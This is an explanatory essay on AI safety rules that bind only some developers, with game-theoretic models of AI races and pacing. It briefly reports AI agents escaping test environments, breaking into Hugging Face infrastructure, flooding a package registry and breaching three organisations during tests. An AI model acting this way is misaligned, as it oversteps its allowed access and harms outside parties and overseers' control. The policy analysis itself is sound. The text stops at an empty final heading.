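# AI safety rules that bind only some developers: when they reduce risk and when they only shift capability

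## What it means for a safety rule to bind some developers and not others

A partial rule is a safety measure, legal or voluntary, that binds some developers of advanced AI but not others. No AI safety measure in force in early December 2026 binds every developer. Laws apply only within certain borders or above a certain size, pledges cover only the companies that sign them, and a company's own policy covers only that company. The developers and states that a rule binds are its insiders, and the rest are outsiders. Supporters of partial rules argue that some restraint is better than none, since an AI system can help an attacker build a weapon or can escape its developer's control. Critics reply that outsiders will do whatever insiders give up, perhaps with less care.

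Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, provided a test case in late 2026 when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had forced the decision and that he was ready to extend the delay.

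Nothing obliged Anthropic's rivals to wait too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary hostile to Amodei's plans. Release dates don't show when a company starts its next training run, so this is only loose evidence that Google carried on as before. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of its own delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

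### The frontier, the lead and the temptation to carry on

The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, whoever holds them. A developer's lead is the number of months of progress it is ahead of another developer. If one company can do in March what a rival manages in June, its lead is three months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay in which he estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a tenth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but it is still easy to see why a company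 would hesitate to make it alone.

That hesitation is a symptom of a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on. Suppose several companies privately agree that another year of safety work would make a disaster less likely, and that a disaster would hurt them all. Each company gets most of that protection if the others wait, whether or not it waits too. If it carries on alone, it also gains customers, staff and investors. So each carries on, and all of them move faster than any of them wanted. A company that benefits from others' restraint without holding back itself is free riding. Some spillovers to rivals are welcome, as when a cautious developer publishes a good safety technique and wants competitors to copy it.

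Employees of the companies described the same problem in an open letter in July 2026, which the newsletter writer Zvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The 1,224 signatories wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that they expect once AI systems automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means developing below maximum speed, so that the tools would exist before anyone needed them. They did not ask for immediate pacing or for an immediate pause, which would stop capability development for a time. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. One tally based on LinkedIn headcounts found signatures from 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's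 and 1.9% of Google's. Zvi noted that no one had signed from SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI.

### Four ways a rule comes to be partial

A rule can leave out a developer that operates outside the rule's jurisdiction, is too small, or did not sign it, or a government may have aimed the rule at a different firm.

The European Union's AI Act binds only some developers, but which ones it binds depends little on where they have their headquarters. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the Act in essence applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market. It therefore binds American companies that sell their models in Europe. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing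 AI models. OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission.

The same episode exposed a gap, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. LawAI's lawyers think the duty to report is more naturally triggered by the involvement of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that month. An incident involving only internal models might never reach the regulator. OpenAI did not report an earlier case, in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software packages. The EU rule thus distinguishes between models within a company as well as between companies.

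American states have also legislated, including California, where the frontier companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a size threshold as well as a territorial limit. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers must report certain incidents involving these models, and large frontier developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar transparency measures.

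A fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time. LawAI's lawyers expect that better algorithms will soon allow models below 10²⁶ FLOP to exceed the capabilities of the current frontier. It is unclear from public data whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above that threshold. The lawyers recommend applying the reporting duty to the developer so that it covers all of a company's models. California may revise the law, since an executive order has directed state agencies to recommend amendments.

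Anthropic drew the line differently in the federal framework it proposed in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the money test would exempt a lab below both financial thresholds, no matter how capable its model was. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem and proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability. Amodei's companion essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, justifies haste by noting that within four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

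Other rules bind only those who sign. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers of general-purpose models can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI signed it, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove its compliance some other way, without the "increased trust" that the Commission has promised signatories.

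The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has no statute behind it and no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page signed by six companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control they promised: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the audits and enforce repairs.

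The accord gained deadlines after a meeting on 3 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after the meeting that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

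Governments can also single out one firm, as the United States did in June 2026 when its export controls temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 (mentioned in passing in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*). Such an order can restrict its target more than any other kind of rule while rivals keep selling similar models.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Whom it leaves out | Does breach have a legal consequence? |
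|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers with models on the EU market | Developers outside that market; perhaps models in internal use only | Yes, including fines |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers below that line | Yes, civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, from 1 January 2027 | Smaller developers | Yes, once in force |
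| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, including OpenAI | Companies that declined, such as Meta | Not under the Code; the AI Act still applies |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | All other developers | No |
| June 2026 order | Anthropic | Its rivals | Yes |

A rule can carry a legal penalty and still change little. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a foreign state could steal a model without the developer having to report it. A rule may also change little if developers write the required documents themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its main policy separate, and he fears that less scrupulous companies could game any required risk report.

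Partial rules can also favour insiders. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September that a handful of powerful labs from one country would be setting the limits for everyone (AP, *The problem with slowing down AI*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to win regulations that shut out competitors. Smaller developers had a more immediate complaint in August, when the government discussed frontier-model rules with the largest companies at the White House and kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The rules could still be good for safety, but these complaints matter to any plan that needs outsiders to join later.

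### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the summer of 2026, would turn the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law. Zvi, who had not yet studied the full text, read its licensing scheme as binding only companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The bill would also create an emergency shutdown power and permanently override state laws in the same field. This federal preemption makes the bill's scope a serious matter. Zvi notes that if the responsible Commerce Department official chose not to enforce the law, the states could not step in.

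The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies above certain dollar thresholds to be able to cut off their models in a crisis. It exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes it as a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, together with a temporary pause on advanced AI development until Congress has passed comprehensive regulation. The bill would drop the distinction between large and small American developers, but it would still not bind foreign developers working abroad. In the same article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI complains that the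 only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October industry draft, which would override certain state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. States have so far led AI regulation, as Lotz observed at the end of November. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Pacing the frontier in the second half of 2026

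The July letter asked for tools, and by September the argument was about using them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow their improvement of AI capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a stronger swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Each of his three steps would bind more developers than the last. Anthropic alone would admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei opposes any slowdown that lets China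 overtake, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the controls on chips and model copying that he would keep. In his sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes federal legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, but he still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In early December Trump still maintained that nobody can brake the technology's development, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

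### Two questions about any partial rule

A rule's safety benefit is how much it reduces total expected harm from all developers. If Anthropic's six weeks produce weights that nobody can steal, or alignment methods that other companies adopt, the rule has a safety benefit even if Google never slows down. If the weeks only let a less careful company reach the same capability first, the rule redistributes capability among developers, and total harm may stay the same or rise.

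The effect of a rule that binds only some developers depends partly on whether that group lasts or grows. Anthropic can end its delay whenever it chooses, and the six signatories of the White House accord can leave without a fine. Each has a reason to do so if staying means losing customers to outsiders. A small restraint may become a large one if members stay and rivals join, but if members leave, the careful developers can end up further behind than when they started.

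## Why rival developers race, and when they would hold back

Developers who race may be in either of two situations, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. A rule that binds only some developers can work in one and fail in the other. The two look the same from outside, because in both, all the developers can end up racing even though they would all prefer that everyone slow down.

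### Two games with the same bad outcome

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to set out the reasoning of people who want their country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

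| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

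The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer that races alone does worse than it would if all developers held back, perhaps because a disaster would ruin it too.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A holds back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to race, A races, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The outcomes where both hold back and where both race are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

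In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule must change the payoffs. With the numbers in the first table, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes joint restraint stable, and a penalty of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. A rule that binds only A leaves A with nothing while B gets 4. In the assurance game, the same one-sided rule could be enough, because once B sees that A cannot race, B's best choice is to hold back too. The rule can be mild as long as B can see it and A cannot easily drop it.

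Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first table is wrong for AI developers. They think a race would raise several catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war, so they lower the payoff of joint racing from 2 to 1. They also doubt that a winner could dominate everyone else, since rivals can steal a model's weights, train their own models on its output or sabotage data centres. They therefore lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. A developer whose rival holds back then does equally well by racing or holding back. Lowering the lone racer's payoff by one more point would give the assurance game.

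Their numbers come from judgement, and someone who believes that a short lead would be decisive will restore the 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival who is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes others more likely to do so.

Changing the size of the risk can turn one game into the other. The equilibrium analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows where this happens in a game between two companies that repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of such a game, devised by Domingos and Han. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 0.2 probability of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The companies earn points in every round and compete for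 a prize. A company that always chooses unsafe development runs a risk p of losing everything it has earned, including the prize.

Two companies that always choose safety get 59 points each. A safe company facing an unsafe one gets 5.4, while its unsafe rival expects 121.6 × (1 − p). If both are unsafe, each expects 68 × (1 − p). When p is below about 0.515, being unsafe gives a higher expected score against either kind of rival, so the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. When p is above about 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria and the companies are in an assurance game.

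The payoffs also determine how much a company must trust its rival for safety to be the better choice. At p = 0.6, it must think its rival is more than 68% likely to choose safety. That threshold rises to 98% at p = 0.52 and falls to 3% at p = 0.9. Anything that makes a disaster more costly to the company that causes it, such as strict liability, should therefore reduce the trust it needs. The game leaves out harm to anyone else. One company's disaster does not affect the other's earnings, which fits a failed product better than a catastrophe. Position in the race also matters to the companies, since the experiment found that falling behind drives unsafe development.

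### How much safety teams give up to win

Developers usually decide how much safety to trade for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that decision. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

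Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team wins with probability 1/n, and the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at the equilibrium safety level, s = µ/(en).

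If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader by setting its safety lower than the leader's by Δ, but this stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/e. The table gives the results for all three cases, where k = en − e + 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
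|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability c | c/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Putting µ = 2 into these formulas gives an idea of the sizes involved.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
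|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams lowers the danger in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. More teams usually raise the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is a strong team that didn't need to take risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, five teams have a 4.0% chance of disaster and two teams 4.7%. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also finds a drawback to having more developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their result as fragmentation moving a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

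The least expected result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues did not study a rule that binds only one team, but its effect can be worked out from their assumptions. If two teams know each other's capability and e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead sets its safety at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a rule forces the leader alone to take full precautions, the runner-up can win with its safety just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. When the leader is 0.8 ahead, the same rule raises the chance of disaster from 20% to about 80%, because the runner-up wins by cutting its safety to just below 0.2. In this model, then, a rule on the leader alone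 reduces risk when the race is close and increases it when the leader is far ahead. A rule on the runner-up alone would let the leader win with full precautions in both cases.

These results depend on a very simple model of the race. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, although in reality an AI system that finishes second could presumably cause one too. All teams feel the same enmity, and a safety method that one team discovers does not help the rest.

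### Rivals that can respond

Developers watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh cite Amodei's call to pace the frontier and ask whether profit-seeking firms could pace themselves without government help. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

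There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster strikes if none has happened yet. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the frontier is already above the threshold when a pause begins, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

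Firm 1's expected payoff is

V₁ = ∫ exp(−rt − Λ(t)) · exp(αA₁(t) − βA₂(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

A₁ and A₂ are the firms' capabilities at time t, and r is the rate at which they discount future profits. Λ(t) is the hazard accumulated up to time t, so exp(−Λ(t)) is the chance that no disaster has happened by then. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Development costs nothing.

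Suppose that the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both keep pace with it forever, each firm's payoff relative to its current profit is P = 1/(r − g(α − β)). Call the payoff from racing forever R. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as 1/R − (r − α + β), which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth R. If the hazard really is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that constant. They then find three regions:

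| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, and no longer a race at full speed in all circumstances |

Let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, so that α − β = 0.2. Both firms' profits grow at 0.2 per unit of time if both race, and at 0.1 if both pace. Racing adds 0.10 of growth, so joint racing beats joint pacing only if the hazard is below 0.10, which corresponds to a chance of about 9.5% that disaster strikes within one unit of time. When the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect this threshold.

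Joint racing remains an equilibrium above 0.10, up to (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 here. When two firms slow down together, each loses some growth but is also harmed less by the other's progress, so its net loss depends on α − β. A firm that slows down against a rival that always races doesn't get that benefit, so its loss depends on the full α.

With a hazard of 0.15 and r = 0.3, the same formula gives the payoffs of firms that fix their speeds forever:

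| | B always paces | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A always paces** | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| **A always races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gets 5 if both pace and 4 if both race, yet each would race whatever the other did. Pacing can still hold if the firms can respond to each other. If B starts racing as soon as A does, A gets 4 instead of 10 by breaking away, so it prefers to keep pacing and get 5. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a permanent race after any departure can sustain joint pacing whenever both firms do better under it than under joint racing, provided the hazard does not exceed (1 − g)α. The threat is believable because racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, firms that are already racing can remain stuck in a race.

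A profit-maximising firm can choose to race even when slowing down would reduce its profit only slightly. In one example, the hazard grows steadily, and a firm at the safety threshold has a lead of 0.10 over a rival that will race regardless. If the firm races from the start, it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less.

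When pacing holds, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, so whether it is compatible with Amodei's refusal to let China overtake depends on how far a rival would go after catching up. A leader also stops waiting if the safety threshold is too far behind its capability, because it would have to forgo profits for a long time while the danger continued. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher and firms are more patient. But if the hazard grows steadily with the distance between capability and the safety threshold, a racing equilibrium remains even when safety research advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

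Self-interested firms can also settle into an equilibrium more dangerous than pacing, in which they take turns at risky development. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard in the middle region is constant, such an equilibrium exists and gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing if r plus the hazard is less than α. The example meets this condition, since 0.45 is less than 0.5. Cooperation between two companies therefore does not guarantee that they stay at the safety threshold.

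### What firms can see of each other

A firm can respond only to what it sees. To represent models that companies use internally before release, Fudenberg and Koh hide each firm's capability for a fixed lag L, during which it produces no profit or risk. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. If the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, pacing fails at any lag, and if it is at or above the upper boundary, pacing can work at any lag. In the middle region, pacing can work only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, secret racing is worth 10 − 6 × exp(−0.1L), which exceeds the 5 from pacing once the lag is longer than about 1.8 units of time. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

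Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by hosting embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a commercial reason to admit outside evaluators, as both have promised to do. It also shows a weakness in rules that apply only when a model reaches the market. Rivals could not have reacted to the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach before the incident, because it was unreleased.

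Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint easier. The findings differ because teams that choose once can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas firms that interact repeatedly can use it to detect a broken promise and respond. Disclosure therefore seems most useful where developers have already agreed on a pace, or could, and less useful where they are racing for a single prize.

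The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on where the safety threshold lies and how large the hazard is, whereas real developers dispute both. The threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a pause produces no additional safety research. In a disaster, the firms lose only their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to society, but if they care only about profit, the pace that suits them may still be too fast for everyone else. The model also has only two firms, and with more, each would have to consider whether the others could sustain pacing without it.

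*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a different model to separately measure three obstacles to slowing down: discounting, the harm that each developer's risk does to the others, and the contest for the prize. The distinction matters for policy because liability, for example, could make a developer bear more of the harm it causes but would not reduce the prize for arriving first.

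### Promises that carry a penalty

Threatening to race is a crude way to enforce restraint, because carrying out the threat hurts everyone. Han and colleagues have instead studied penalties aimed at the team that misbehaves. They use evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. This suits an industry where developers notice who is winning but don't work out a perfect equilibrium.

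In one basic model of an AI race, a team that skips precautions develops AI s times as fast as a careful one, but runs a risk p of losing everything it has gained. When the race is short and the prize is so large that other earnings hardly matter, two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams also share it, s times as quickly, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Careful development is better for the teams as a group when p is above 1 − 1/s. It takes over the population of teams only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless team also wins the whole prize whenever it races a careful one. If careless teams are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, the teams would do better if they were all careful, but they tend to become careless.

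A regulator could punish all unsafe development, but when the risk is below 33% this would stop risk-taking that benefits the teams as a group. Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) call this over-regulation and propose an alternative in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. Teams choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and their peers or an institution sanction only those that join and then break it. In the short races they studied, this led to socially beneficial outcomes across the whole range of risks.

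The proposal falls between the kinds of rule now in force. The White House accord is voluntary but has no formal penalty for breaking its terms, and in this model the penalty is what makes the agreement effective. SB 53 has penalties, but developers above its compute threshold cannot opt out. The model also assumes that someone can tell when a team has broken its promise, which is difficult if the team keeps an internal AI model hidden. The 33% boundary counts only the teams' own earnings. If a disaster would also hurt the public, safety becomes worthwhile at a lower risk, and letting teams refuse the agreement looks much less attractive.

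### When a weak rule lowers safety

The developers discussed so far are rivals doing the same job, but many AI laws distinguish a company that makes a general-purpose model from the businesses that adapt it, such as a firm that turns a language model into a tool for hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, asked what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of these companies. In their game, the model's maker invests first. The company adapting it then adds its own investment in safety or performance, and the two split the revenue. If either withdraws, both get nothing.

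The simplest example in Laufer and colleagues has one creator and one specialist, who can invest only in safety. Revenue equals the final level of safety and is split equally between them, and each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, the creator builds safety up to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

If a rule now requires only the specialist to reach at least 0.49, final safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that level. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it invests nothing. The creator's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist keeps about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone has the same effect, and a floor near the bottom of that range cuts safety by almost a quarter.

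A safety floor of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the specialist doubles final safety to 1 and raises each player's profit to 0.25. Both players would have preferred this outcome, but they could not reach it by agreement without a rule. Once the creator had made its larger investment, the specialist would have profited by adding less than it had promised, and the creator would have expected this. The rule holds both players to the promise, much as a penalty for defecting does in a prisoner's dilemma.

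Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this simple type, some weak safety floor backfires, however the players split the revenue, as long as each gets some. When they added performance as a second quality, backfiring still occurred in every game where the players would invest in both qualities without a rule. Backfiring does not occur when the rule covers only the creator. In their simulations, rules on both players produced the best combinations of safety and performance.

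The mechanism depends on the floor being weak. If the regulator required the specialist alone to reach 1, the same formulas show that safety would rise to 1, though the creator would take all the profit. The model also includes only one creator. If the specialist could turn to a rival, that might limit how much work the creator could push downstream. The model also assumes that later investment can only add to safety, but adapting an AI model can remove safeguards its creator built in, especially when its weights are open. In that case, a floor on the creator alone would offer less protection than the economic model suggests.

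## Telling a safety benefit from a redistribution of capability

Whether a rule on one developer makes everyone safer depends partly on how the harms from different developers combine. Economists first studied this question for public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone once they are built. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer described three ways in which individual contributions produce a shared result. The contributions may add up. The smallest may decide the outcome, as when each landowner on an island builds a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest. Or only the best may count, as when several batteries fire at a single incoming missile. Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to international problems, Barrett in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In Barrett's examples, climate change depends on the sum of all countries'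 emissions, while smallpox could have returned from any one country that failed to eliminate it.

### How AI harms combine

Harm is additive when each developer's accidents do separate damage, as in the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and hijacked a public website, an episode mentioned in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A rule that had stopped only Anthropic's models would have spared those three victims, but OpenAI's agents could still have attacked Hugging Face. We can't tell from these incidents which company is more careful without knowing how much each ran its agents and whether each disclosed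 everything that went wrong.

Weakest-link harm can come from a single careless release. The clearest case would be a developer publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can recall the copies. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of publishing such a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A rule that stops five of them lowers the chance to 41%, and a rule that stops nine lowers it to 10%. Each additional developer bound reduces the risk by more than the one before, from about 4 percentage points for the first to 10 for the last. But if one developer outside the rule is certain to publish, the risk stays at 100% however many others the rule binds.

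Other harms depend on how capable the most advanced system is. A model that escapes human control is more dangerous if it is more capable than anything available to stop it. The disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's game is of this kind. A rule that binds only a company that is behind does not reduce these risks. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses while its rival continues at full speed, the frontier stands still until the rival catches up and moves it forward. The pause therefore delays the frontier by three months, even if the leader never resumes.

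| Kind of harm | AI example | What total harm depends on | Effect of binding one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Break-ins by AI agents | The sum of all developers' accidents | Removes that developer's part |
| Weakest-link | Publication of a dangerous model's weights | The least careful developer | Small unless nearly all others are bound or careful |
| Frontier-driven | Loss of control over the most capable system | The most advanced developer | At most a delay equal to its lead, and none if it is behind |

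Cyberattacks belong in more than one row. Many models can find simple software flaws, so restricting one of them does little to stop an attacker who needs only a simple flaw. Stronger models can exploit flaws that others cannot, so restricting the strongest model matters more against attacks that depend on those flaws. But the same skill helps defenders. Like one of Hirshleifer's missile batteries, a single excellent system that finds a flaw before attackers do can protect everyone who installs the repair. A rule that restricts the leading model can therefore also weaken defense.

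### The break-even point

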